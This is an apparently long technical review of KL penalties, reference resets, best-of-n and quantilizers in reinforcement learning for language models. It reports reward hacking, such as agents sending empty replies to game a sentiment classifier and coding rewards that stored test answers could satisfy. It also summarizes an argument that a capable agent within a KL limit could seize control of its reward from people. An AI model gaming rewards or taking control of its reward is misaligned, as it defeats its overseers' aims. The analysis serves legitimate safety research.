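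The most reliable method restarted every round from the demonstration-trained model and trained the proxy on all comparisons collected so far. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed each round, although the gains became smaller. First-round policies had negative gold scores beyond a KL of about 200 nats, while fourth-round policies kept positive scores even at high KL. The coefficients evidently changed, but the later proxies also had more training data.

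Continuing from the previous round's policy worked much worse. These policies began each later round far from the demonstration-trained model. They over-optimized again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth, even though each round had a new proxy. Starting from a weighted average of the previous round's starting and final weights gave steady improvement on average but did not fix the most over-optimized runs. New comparisons can make the proxy more accurate without fixing a policy that has already learned to exploit earlier proxies.

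Wolf and colleagues did not report whether √KL adds across rounds, and that assumption appears to remain untested.

### Why a fixed reference can stall learning

Restarting from the original model limits how far the policy can go, as does a strong penalty for leaving it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) proved in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that training with a fixed reference can be extremely slow and that resets can avoid the problem. They describe a model by its response coverage, the average over prompts of 1/p, where p is the model's probability of giving a highest-reward response. A coverage of 6 means it takes six attempts on average to sample such a response, so lower numbers are better.

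Their negative result concerns REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind PPO and GRPO, which are the usual reinforcement learning methods for language models. They constructed a problem with one prompt and a base model whose coverage is at most 6. Best-of-n needs only a few samples to find a best response there, but REINFORCE needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with 1/√ε to get within ε of the highest reward. This holds even with exact gradients, and with any strength of KL penalty toward the base model, including none.

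A simple example shows how training can start to go wrong. Suppose that a model gives the best answer 10% of the time, a slightly worse one 70% of the time and a useless one 20% of the time, with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0. The average reward is 0.73. REINFORCE changes each answer's logit (the number that sets its probability) by an amount proportional to

probability × (reward − average reward).

This is 0.027 for the best answer and 0.119 for the slightly worse one. The average reward rises, but the best answer becomes less likely. In the construction by Huang and colleagues, the best answer becomes exponentially rare before training recovers. Its influence on the update is weighted by its probability, so progress almost stops. The researchers call this coverage collapse.

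A fixed KL penalty does not solve the problem at any strength. A strong penalty keeps the best response available but holds the model too close to the base to reach a high reward, while one weak enough to allow a high reward does not prevent the collapse.

Resetting the reference allows a strong penalty in each round and a large total improvement. In round t the target is the distribution proportional to

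π_t(y) · exp(η·r(y)),

where π_t is the latest policy, r is the reward and a smaller η means a stronger penalty. If every round reaches its target exactly, the exponents add, and after t rounds the policy is proportional to π_base(y) · exp(tη·r(y)). Highest-reward responses never become less likely, and the average reward is within log C/(ηt) of the maximum, where C is the base model's coverage.

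Real training only approximates each target. Huang and colleagues proved that if every approximation is close enough, T rounds still bring the reward within log(2C)/(ηT) of the maximum. For most prompts, every intermediate policy also gives a highest-reward response at least half as often as the base did. With C = 6 and η = 1, guaranteeing a reward within 0.01 of the maximum takes 249 rounds.

"Close enough" here means within about 6 billionths of a nat of the target in each round. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it is much stricter than common practice, which Huang and colleagues describe as one to four gradient steps per round. They also proved that a simplified version of PPO with resets needs a number of steps that grows only polynomially, roughly as 1/ε³. That proof covers models that learn weights over fixed features and give one complete response per prompt. It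 explains why resets can help, but it doesn't predict how much they help a particular language model.

### When the reward contains errors

The theory defines the goal as maximizing the given reward, so the "best" response is the one that scores highest. This is a reasonable way to study optimization, but it leaves out errors in the reward.

In the one-in-1,000 example, suppose the errors score one point more than all other outputs and η = 1. Each exact round multiplies the odds of an error by e, or about 2.7. After ten rounds, 96% of outputs are errors. No round moves the policy more than 0.13 nats from its latest reference, and the ten divergences sum to 0.48 nats, but the final policy is 6.4 nats from the original.

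The coverage guarantee makes matters worse in this case because it ensures that training keeps the errors, whereas a coverage collapse under a fixed reference might have made them rarer by accident. More reliable optimization helps only to the extent that the reward is right.

### Recipes that reset or drop the penalty

NVIDIA researchers introduced reference resets for long reasoning runs in ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). A later revision of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that the resets were motivated by standard training stalling after a few hundred steps, because the accumulated KL from a fixed reference comes to dominate the objective.

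*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes how the same group trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in eight consecutive runs. The model had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. The researchers used a small KL penalty coefficient of 0.0001. When they simply extended the first run, scores on competitive programming problems fell sharply. They then reset the reference to a recent checkpoint, cleared the optimizer's internal state and continued with the same settings, and validation scores improved again. Later, they reset the reference and optimizer again when progress stalled or KL suddenly rose.

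The final model improved on its starting point by an average of 14.7% on mathematics benchmarks and 13.9% on coding. The resets probably helped, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the new reference from that of the cleared optimizer. The later runs also changed the training data, rewards and number of responses sampled per prompt.

Liu and colleagues argue that programmatically checked rewards avoid the weaknesses of learned reward models. But their reward for coding was the fraction of test cases passed, so a program that returned stored answers to those tests would get full marks. In the third run, the model also unexpectedly began repeating its answers and failing to stop, so they added a penalty for responses that didn't end properly.

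Other developers remove the KL penalty. According to Liu and colleagues, these developers argue that models naturally move away from the reference as they learn long chains of reasoning. Liu and colleagues think this applies mainly to models without demonstration training, and they found a small penalty useful for a model that could already reason. Huang and colleagues list DeepSeek's models and Kimi K1.5 and K2 among those trained with resets, and DAPO, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Olmo 3 among the recipes without regularization.

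Removing the penalty can also destabilize training. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained small models from scratch with GRPO and penalized KL from the policy that had generated the latest batch. Without this penalty, the error rose during training on tasks that gave a reward only at the end. Such a penalty controls the size of each update but not the total distance from the starting policy.

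Even without an explicit penalty, PPO discourages large changes from a recent policy. Gao and colleagues noted that this constraint indirectly slows the growth of KL from the initial policy. The constraint also seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit penalty for moving away from the initial policy, but they did not know why.

### Recording total movement without penalizing it

A fixed reference is useful for measurement even when it is a poor choice for the penalty. Developers can reset the reference used in training and still record the KL divergence from the first checkpoint. They can estimate it from a small sample of the current model's outputs without extra gradient steps, and they can do this after training if they kept the checkpoints.

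Sessa and colleagues measured KL from the original reference when they trained a Gemma model with 7 billion parameters using J-BOND. They compared an anchor that moved gradually with one that they replaced every 50 steps. Both runs gained reward at the same rate, but the model with the gradual anchor stayed much closer to the original reference, which KL from the anchor alone would not have shown.

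Keeping the fixed penalty might not have limited the total much anyway. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty coefficient is β, the best policy can be up to 1/β nats from the reference. *Scaling Up RL* uses a β of 0.0001, which allows up to 10,000 nats. Wolf and colleagues used the same coefficient, and their first-round policies moved more than 200 nats from the demonstration-trained model. A stronger penalty would give a meaningful limit, but it could prevent useful learning.

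Total KL is still an imperfect measure of how much a model has exploited the score. Chen, Wang and Yan (*Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, 2026) updated models many times on a fixed batch of answers to 1,000 prompts. Performance rose quickly and then levelled off, while the models' output probabilities kept drifting. They then trained the starting model to imitate the heavily updated one, while limiting its divergence from the policy that had generated the batch. The resulting model performed as well as the heavily updated one or better, with a much smaller KL divergence.

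Much of the first model's movement was therefore unnecessary. A developer who sees a large KL from the first checkpoint still has to measure the error rate directly.

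## Best-of-n from a model narrowed by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning often leaves a model with fewer distinct answers. If most of the n candidates are the same, there is little to choose between, and the true KL divergence of the best-of-n distribution from the trained model is well below log n − (n − 1)/n. This divergence can be small even if training has moved the model very far from the original reference.

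### How far the formula can overstate the divergence

Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all n draws produce it, which happens with probability 1/2^n. The KL divergence is

log 2 − h(1/2^n),

where h(x) = −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x). As n grows, h goes to zero and the divergence approaches log 2, or 0.69 nats, but never exceeds it. The formula gives 5.91 nats at n = 1,000 and keeps growing.

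Any model with a single top-scoring output has a similar limit. If the base gives that output probability ε, best-of-n returns it almost every time once n is much larger than 1/ε, and the divergence tends to log(1/ε).

The Rényi entropy of order 2 measures how rarely a sampler repeats itself:

H₂ = −log Σ p(y)².

If a model chooses evenly among L outputs, H₂ is log L, so exp(H₂) measures the effective number of outputs. The sum in the definition of H₂ is the probability that two draws are identical. The earlier bound on the formula's error uses the same probability, so that bound equals 2n(n − 1)·exp(−H₂).

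A model that gives one answer 95% of the time has an H₂ of at most 0.10 nats, or about 1.1 effective outputs. At n = 1,000, the upper bound then allows an error of 1.8 million nats, which is no help. Beirami and colleagues also proved a lower bound. When n is much larger than 1/ε, the formula is too high by at least about

log(nε) − (n − 1)/n.

Each tenfold increase in n therefore adds about 2.3 nats to the error and almost nothing to the true divergence.

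Nobody can list every text a language model might write, so an exact calculation is usually impossible. The estimator that Beirami and colleagues propose needs only ε, now the model's probability of the output that best-of-n selected:

(1 − ε)^n · [log n + (n − 1)·log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + [1 − (1 − ε)^n] · log([1 − (1 − ε)^n]/ε).

The first term applies the smooth calculation to everything below the selected output, and the second gives the selected output a single density ratio. At n = 1,000, the estimate is 0.05 nats for ε = 0.95, 4.60 for ε = 0.01 and 5.91 for ε = 10⁻⁹. The researchers conjecture, but have not proved, that its average over repeated runs is never below the true divergence. Tens of thousands of random numerical tests were consistent with this. When they asked the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 for the capital of France, the formula was already much too high at about n = 20.

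The divergence can also level off and later rise again. In another of their examples, four equally likely outputs have almost all the probability, and a fifth output scores highest but has a probability of only one in 10,000. The divergence levels off near log 4, or 1.39 nats, and starts climbing towards 9.2 only when n approaches 10,000. A developer who sees it level off at n = 100 therefore can't conclude that a larger n would be harmless.

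### One answer with 95% of the probability

Suppose the answer key for a mathematics problem is wrong, and answers get full marks if they match the key and zero otherwise. The original reference model gives the key's answer once in 1,000 attempts. Reinforcement learning with the same key raises that to 95% without changing the relative probabilities of the other answers.

| n | Formula (nats) | True KL from the trained model | KL from the original reference | Wrong answer, best-of-n from the trained model | Wrong answer, best-of-n from the original |
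|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 6.36 | 95% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 6.87 | 99.75% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.05 | 6.91 | almost 100% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.05 | 6.91 | almost 100% | 63% |

As n grows, the true divergence from the trained model approaches log(1/0.95), or 0.05 nats. The divergence from the original model approaches log(1/0.001), or 6.91 nats, and the trained model is already 6.36 nats from the original before any selection. At n = 1,000 the formula gives 5.91 nats, which happens to be fairly close to the divergence from the original, but at n = 10 it gives only 1.40.

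The corrected figure is more accurate than the formula, but also more misleading if someone reads it as a measure of safety. The model was already wrong 95% of the time before selection, so the largest density ratio is only 1/0.95, and selection can make the wrong answer at most 1.05 times as likely.

A developer can detect the earlier movement without computing the probability of any text. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses the data-processing inequality to show that if an answer's probability rises from α to η, the KL divergence is at least

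η log(η/α) + (1 − η) log((1 − η)/(1 − α)).

Here that gives 6.36 nats before any selection. Estimating α and η requires only samples from the two models, although it takes many samples if the answer is rare.

A low win rate can also reveal the repetition. Beirami and colleagues proved that best-of-n outscores a single draw from its base at most n/(n + 1) of the time, counting a tie as half a win. At n = 1,000 that limit is 99.9%, but the rate in this example is only 52.5%, because the single draw is usually the same answer that best-of-n selects.

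### Different texts with the same score

A model narrowed by reinforcement learning can have almost no variety in its final answers and still rarely repeat a long solution word for word. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) distinguishes the entropy of whole responses from that of individual tokens and that of extracted final answers.

The score determines which kind of variety matters. If a reward model gives every text a different score, the formula can be nearly exact even when 95% of the texts reach the same answer. If the score depends only on the answer and ties are broken at random, all texts with the same answer have the same density ratio, so the divergence over texts equals the divergence over scores, which is 0.05 nats in the example.

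Soft best-of-n, described earlier, picks candidates with probability proportional to exp(r/β). *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) estimates the procedure's divergence as log n minus the entropy of these selection probabilities, so the estimate is zero when all the candidates have equal scores.

The estimate's average over many sets of candidates is provably an upper bound on the true divergence. It exceeds the divergence reached with unlimited candidates by less than log 2. In a test with eight possible outputs, the divergence stayed fairly small when the high-scoring outputs were already likely under the base. An older bound, which uses only n, β and the range of scores, did not reflect this.

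### Fewer solutions after training

Researchers usually measure variety in problem-solving by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. For non-binary scores, max@k is the average highest score among k samples, which is the average proxy score of best-of-k.

In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO and rewarded it for the fraction of tests each program passed. They used 2,490 problems from CodeContests, a programming competition dataset, and kept 276 for evaluation. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a mathematics model of the same size on about 7,500 problems.

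| Model | Evaluation | Pass@1, before → after | Pass@k for large k, before → after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | CodeContests | 21.1% → 25.7% | 54.1% → 51.6% (k = 128) | Bagirov and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | LiveCodeBench | 21.1% → 26.8% | 51.0% → 49.3% (k = 128) | Bagirov and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 64.5% → 77.5% | 96.2% → 93.0% (k = 256) | Chen and colleagues |
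| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2025 | 7.4% → 10.8% | 53.3% → 46.7% (k = 256) | Chen and colleagues |

On CodeContests, going from one sample to 128 raised the pass rate by 33 percentage points before training and 26 afterwards. The AIME result is less certain because the exam has only 30 problems and the fall amounts to two of them. *What Broke & Why* reports the same crossover in a larger model, Qwen3-14B, where pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.

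Measures of the outputs also show less variety. In the coding experiment, the distribution of entropy shifted towards zero. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) compared a Qwen2.5 model's correct solutions before and after GRPO. After GRPO, they were less diverse on all six mathematics benchmarks by each of three measures.

Long training can reduce the variety of a model's answers while barely improving the accuracy of any single one. Chen and colleagues found that between the 5th and 20th passes through the training data, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

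The usual KL penalty does little to prevent this loss. A model can stop producing a solution that the base gave 1% of the time while adding only 0.01 nats of KL, because KL from the base is an average over the new model's outputs. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that pass@k declined with or without this penalty. It recommends forward KL, which averages over the reference model's outputs and so heavily penalizes dropping any of them.

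Changing the reward can help too. Bagirov and colleagues trained directly for max@k by crediting each program with the highest score in every group of k that contained it. The trained model's pass@128 on CodeContests was 55.3%, slightly above the untrained model's 54.1%, and its pass@1 was 24.8%. Ordinary training did not always reduce large-k performance. In one longer run, it raised max@128 on LiveCodeBench from 0.598 to 0.627. But max@k is still a proxy score, so training for it also rewards stored answers.

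### Whether training adds new abilities

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model's existing solutions more likely. It found that trained models' reasoning was already within the base model's distribution, and that the range of problems a model could solve often narrowed as training progressed. But learning from a stronger model's answers could add new reasoning patterns.

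*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports part of this view. It examined 29 grade-school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. In another experiment, however, 2,000 more training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, which the paper interprets as a modest but real gain in reasoning.

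Chen and colleagues argue that a model may have learned something new even if its pass@256 falls. Training typically samples eight answers per problem. One correct answer among the eight suggests a success rate of about 1/8, and at that rate at least one of 256 attempts will almost certainly succeed. Further training on the problem can't noticeably raise its pass@256, but it can still make the model's answers less varied.

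Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also reports solving problems that the base model missed in 256 attempts, using a curriculum based on what the model could already solve. Ordinary training lowered average pass@256 slightly.

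These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. An answer with a probability of one in 1,000 fails to appear in 256 samples 77% of the time, so a problem that looks newly solvable after training may have been solvable before, but only rarely. The evidence shows that training can make some very rare solutions common, but it doesn't establish that they were absent from the base model.

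The same uncertainty applies to exploits of the score. If training only amplifies what a model already does, developers could find many future exploits by drawing many samples from the original reference model. But they would probably miss an exploit that had a one-in-a-million probability before training, and training might still make it common.

### How the quality of the base affects best-of-n

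*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* bounds the regret of best-of-n, its expected shortfall in true reward compared with the best possible policy. Let e be the largest difference between proxy and true reward on any output, and R the maximum reward. Let a be the base's probability of giving an output with the highest proxy reward, and b its probability of giving one with the highest true reward. The regret is at most

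e·(1/√a + 1/√b) + 2R·√(½ log(1 + (1/a − 1)/n)).

In the paper, 1/a and 1/b measure the quality of the reference under the proxy and true rewards, with lower values better. In the answer-key example, training improves 1/a from 1,000 to 1.05. But if the original model gave the right answer 20% of the time, the trained model gives it only 1% of the time, so 1/b worsens from 5 to 100.

The theorem gives no useful guarantee in this example, because the bound is at least 2 and regret can't exceed 1. The bound is that high because the wrong answer gets full marks, which makes e and R both 1. Narrowing helps when the proxy is accurate. Suppose e is 0.01 and the same answer is best by both measures. At n = 1,000, the bound is about 1.8 if the base gives that answer once in 1,000 attempts, and 0.03 if the base gives it 95% of the time.

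A simpler argument gives a tighter bound for ordinary best-of-n. If any candidate has the highest possible proxy reward, best-of-n returns such an output, and its true reward is at most 2e below the best. The chance that no candidate does is (1 − a)^n, so the regret is at most

2e + R·(1 − a)^n.

This gives 0.39 for the rare answer and 0.02 for the common one. It doesn't depend on b, because a proxy that is accurate on every output can't score a bad answer far above a good one.

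The paper's experiment used the 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model, and another language model judged the answers. With a weak reward model, performance fell at large n, and soft best-of-n made this drop smaller. The experiment varied the reward model but not the base model, so it doesn't test how much the base model's quality matters.

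## A sampler that imitates a trusted source imperfectly

A base distribution can be unsafe even if nobody has trained it on the proxy score. Language models learn much of their behaviour by imitating people, and an imitator gives some probability to things those people would never do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that maximizes an imperfect reward under a limit on its KL divergence from such an imitator.

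### Close to the imitator but far from the person

Suppose a careful person never makes a certain error, and a model trained to imitate this person makes it once in 1,000 outputs but otherwise behaves identically. Imitation training minimizes the KL divergence of the person from the model, averaged over the person's outputs. Here that divergence is −log 0.999, or about 0.001 nats, so the imitation looks almost perfect by this measure. If reinforcement learning then raises the error rate to 10%, the new policy's KL divergence from the model is only 0.37 nats, but its divergence from the person is infinite because it sometimes makes an error the person never makes.

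KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Cohen and colleagues prove this with a policy identical to the imitator. The policy's divergence from the imitator is zero and the trusted person's divergence from the imitator is tiny, but the policy's divergence from the person is infinite.

### A reward-seeking policy within the KL limit

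The main theorem concerns an idealized imitator called Solomonoff induction. It uses every program that predicts the next action, giving each an initial weight of 2^(−length), with length in bits. It then reweights the programs by how well they predicted the demonstrations. No computer can run this procedure exactly, but it is a standard model of very careful prediction with few prior assumptions.

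The proof pairs every program with a slightly longer one. The longer program behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and from then on it pursues near-maximal reward. The demonstrations can't tell the two apart, because the event isn't in them. If the extra code takes Δ bits, the longer programs hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. Once the event occurs, the imitator therefore gives every sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. The policy's density ratio is at most 2^Δ, and its KL divergence from the imitator is at most Δ·log 2 nats. (The published theorem states a looser limit.)

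The extra code has to describe the event, the reward and a target level of reward, and include a short search procedure. None of this depends on how long the agent will run. If Δ were 30 bits, a lifetime limit of 21 nats would permit near-maximal reward from the event onwards. The agent could also wait for a suitable event by copying the imitator, which uses none of its KL allowance.

The theorem shows that such a policy exists within the limit, but not that training would find it. This result is alarming only if near-maximal reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues support that premise with earlier arguments that a very capable agent could secure its reward by taking control of it from people. They also assume that the agent is clever enough to recognize this strategy.

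More demonstrations help only slowly. Their number doesn't appear in the formula, so they help only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't yet occurred. The researchers prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Such events arise just because time passes. An agent's trillionth step, for example, is new when it happens but takes only a few words to describe, and the same is true of later steps with round numbers. The researchers compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unfamiliar road conditions despite enormous datasets.

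Replacing KL with total variation distance would weaken the constraint, even if the base were a perfect copy of the person. An agent allowed a distance of 1% could move 1% of its probability to the highest-scoring action, even if the person never takes it. Any finite limit on KL from the person would rule that action out.

### A teacher who stops talking

To see whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in written conversations. The base was Mixtral-8x7B, a pretrained language model that also wrote the student's lines. A separate classifier rewarded the agent, from 0 to 1, for how positive the student's replies sounded. They built the agent's network so that its KL from Mixtral over a whole conversation could not exceed a fixed limit. They trained three agents with a limit of 20 nats and four with a limit of 10, and discarded one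 of the 10-nat agents because it had learned too little.

The 20-nat agents learned to send empty replies. The student then sent empty replies too, and the classifier scored those at a neutral 0.5. These agents also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the 256 tokens. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, because after a few empty replies Mixtral also predicted more of them. The 10-nat agents did the same with moderate success. As judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo picked the untrained base over the 20-nat agents in 89% of comparisons and over the 10-nat agents in 85%.

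The researchers then doubled the length of the conversations without raising the KL budget. Average KL per token fell, but empty replies remained about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. The researchers therefore recommend tracking total KL, since KL per token can be low even when behaviour has changed permanently.

With a KL divergence of ten nats from the base, an agent can always do something that the base does only once in 22,000 attempts. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the conversations in Mixtral's training data has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence, so they infer that the agent was further from the data than from the model. That is plausible, but they did not measure how often such conversations occur in the data. The experiment also tested only part of the theory, because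 it showed that one simple policy, silence, earned a high reward, but not that high-reward policies are simple in general.

The paper describes a KL penalty toward a predictive base as universal among leading language models, but some developers now leave it out. Besides the recipes mentioned earlier, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) names GLM-4.5 as an example. Omitting the penalty doesn't solve the problem, because it removes the limit altogether.

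### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator as the base. It keeps a set of models that still explain the demonstrations reasonably well, and gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. If an action has probabilities of 0.2, 0.05 and 0 under three models, the imitator gives it 0. The imitator's probabilities usually sum to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it asks a person what to do.

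If the set includes the true model of the person, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. A policy's KL from the imitator is then at least as large as its KL from the person, so limiting the first also limits the second. Likewise, if a policy makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as the imitator does, it makes none more than 1/q times as likely as the person does. The true model stays in the set with probability at least 1 − δ if the threshold for dropping models is below δ times the true model's initial weight.

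The imitator asks for help less often as it learns, and the cubes of its probabilities of asking have a finite sum over unlimited time. But nobody knows how to approximate this imitator efficiently for a large language model, so the proposal has no experimental support. An ensemble of trained models might be a start, though the researchers hesitate to rely on one where a mistake could be catastrophic. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) puts the pessimism in the reward model instead, and reports that its policies then needed no KL penalty.

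### Unlimited error at almost no KL

A small KL divergence would not be sufficient even if the sampler copied the trusted source perfectly. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, by Kwa and his coauthors, shows that when errors are heavy-tailed, proxy scores can be unlimited even at an arbitrarily small KL. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential in t.

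For example, suppose the proxy overrates outputs by more than t with probability 1/t² under the base, for every t of at least 1. The average error is then 2. For a large t, a policy can raise the probability of errors above t to 1/√t without changing the relative probabilities of outputs within each side of t. Errors above t average 2t, so they add about 2√t to the average score. The policy's KL divergence from the base is only about (1.5 log t)/√t.

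| t | How often the policy makes an error above t | KL from the base (nats) | Average error | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 22 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.13 | 202 | 1 million |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 0.020 | 2,002 | 1 billion |
| 100 million | 0.01% | 0.0027 | 20,002 | 1 trillion |

The general proof constructs a policy that raises the probability of errors above t to c/t, for any constant c. These errors contribute at least c to the average error, while the policy's KL divergence from the base is at most about (c/t)·log(1/base probability). For a heavy-tailed error, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t grows. If true utility is light-tailed, its average under the policy approaches a value no higher than its average under the base. The policy is also hard to recognize from its outputs, because it behaves like the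 base almost all the time.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with best-of-n. A sampler returns the best of n candidates with probability 1/log n and a random candidate otherwise. Its divergence from the base never exceeds 1 nat, because best-of-n is at most log n nats from the base. If scores exceed x with probability exp(−√x), the average score of best-of-n grows like (log n)², so the mixture's average grows without limit, like log n.

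How often this happens depends on the reward. Kwa and his coauthors tested two open reward models on random text and on text from a chat model, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text with an unusually high score. Using the best text they found in 1% of replies would have added 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only 0.026. They expect heavier tails where rewards depend on outcomes such as profits, or where an agent can exploit a flaw in a physics simulator.

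A reader of the forum version, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, objected that rewards large enough to drive training would stand out as outliers. The researchers agreed and changed their description of detecting the problem from "impossible" to "difficult", but they remained concerned about future training methods whose rewards people can't inspect. Bounding the reward would prevent unlimited scores, but it can introduce other errors. For example, a trading agent whose reward caps profits and losses has no reason to keep a loss from growing far beyond the cap.

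### When a KL limit is enough

If the errors are light-tailed, a KL limit does control their average. Mroueh shows that if a score's tails under the base are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a policy's average score exceeds the base's by at most

√(2σ² · KL).

With σ = 1, a policy within 0.02 nats can gain at most 0.2, and one within 2 nats can gain at most 2. The same inequality applies to the error if the error has such tails. It also bounds any cost with a known maximum, since such a cost has no extreme values.

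Controlling the average error doesn't ensure that optimization improves true utility. The light-tailed result mentioned earlier, in which loosening the penalty raises utility without limit, also requires the error to be independent of utility and utility to have no upper limit. It isn't enough for the error to average zero at every level of utility. Suppose utility is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 when utility is between −1 and 1 but zero otherwise. An output that scores above 10 then almost certainly has a utility of at most 1 and an error above 9, because an error that large is far more likely than a utility above 10.

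Kwa and his coauthors suspect that such dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall even though reward models seem to have light tails. Optimizing for high error may also favour features people dislike.

### Why a density cap behaves differently

KL averages the logarithm of the density ratio over the policy's outputs, while an output's contribution to expected cost is proportional to the ratio itself. In the table above, errors that become a million times as likely add only 0.13 nats to the KL, because the policy makes them 1% of the time and log 1,000,000 is 13.8.

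A quantilizer makes any output at most 1/q times as likely as the base does, and best-of-n makes it at most n times as likely. The cost bounds derived earlier therefore hold however heavy the tail, provided the base's expected cost is finite. If the cost is the amount by which the proxy overrates an output, the base in the example has an expected cost of 2, so the bound is 20 when q = 0.1 or n = 10. The 0.1-quantilizer has an expected cost of 6.3, and best-of-10 has one of 5.7. A policy without such a limit has an expected cost of 2,002, even though it is only 0.02 nats from the same base.

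Limits between these two are also possible. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting any Rényi divergence of order above 1 keeps the average reward finite when the probability that the reward exceeds x falls at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), for some positive θ. In their experiments, higher orders reduced the growth of extreme scores and brought proxy and gold rewards closer together than KL did. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) adds a chi-squared penalty to preference training and obtains a guarantee that depends on how well the reference covers the target policy.

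A cap limits harm but doesn't guarantee a benefit. Apart from ties, a quantilizer selects only outputs above a score threshold, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* also analyses such selection. If the error in the score is independent of utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average utility of the selected outputs approaches the base distribution's average as the threshold rises. A quantilizer with a very small q would then pick outputs with huge errors and ordinary utility.

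A cap on the density ratio also doesn't correct a bad imitation. The reward-seeking policy in the theorem by Cohen and colleagues has a density ratio of at most 2^Δ relative to the imitator, so any cap of 2^Δ or more allows it. In the simpler example, the imitator makes an error one time in 1,000 that the person never makes, and a 0.001-quantilizer could make that error every time.

### The probability of a single bad event

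A KL limit does constrain how often a policy can cause any one event, though only weakly. Let p₀ be the event's probability under the base and p its probability under the policy. The data-processing bound from the answer-key example gives

KL ≥ p log(p/p₀) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)).

The terms p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) are never below −log 2, and −(1 − p) log(1 − p₀) is never negative. Dropping the latter leaves KL ≥ p log(1/p₀) − log 2, which rearranges to

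P(E) ≤ (KL + log 2)/log(1/p₀(E)).

*Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017) gives this short proof. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (Liu, Fan and Gündüz, 2026) derives corresponding bounds for other divergences. For a chi-squared divergence of χ², the limit is p₀ + √(p₀(1 − p₀)χ²), and for a density ratio of at most γ, it is γp₀.

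A 0.1-quantilizer on a continuous base has a maximum density ratio of 10, a chi-squared divergence of 9 and a KL divergence of 2.30 nats. The next table shows what a developer can conclude from each figure alone.

| Event's probability under the base | Limit from the density ratio | Limit from chi-squared | Limit from KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 1% | 9.6% | 43% |
| One in a million | 0.001% | 0.3% | 22% |
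| One in a billion | 0.000001% | 0.009% | 14% |

Making the event a million times rarer under the base lowers the KL limit only from 43% to 14%. To guarantee from KL alone that a 2.30-nat policy causes a catastrophe at most 1% of the time, this formula would require a base probability of about e^(−300). The formula is also looser at small divergences than the inequality it came from. At zero KL, it gives a limit of 10% for a one-in-1,000 event, whose true probability is still 0.1%.

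### Low expected cost matters more than training history

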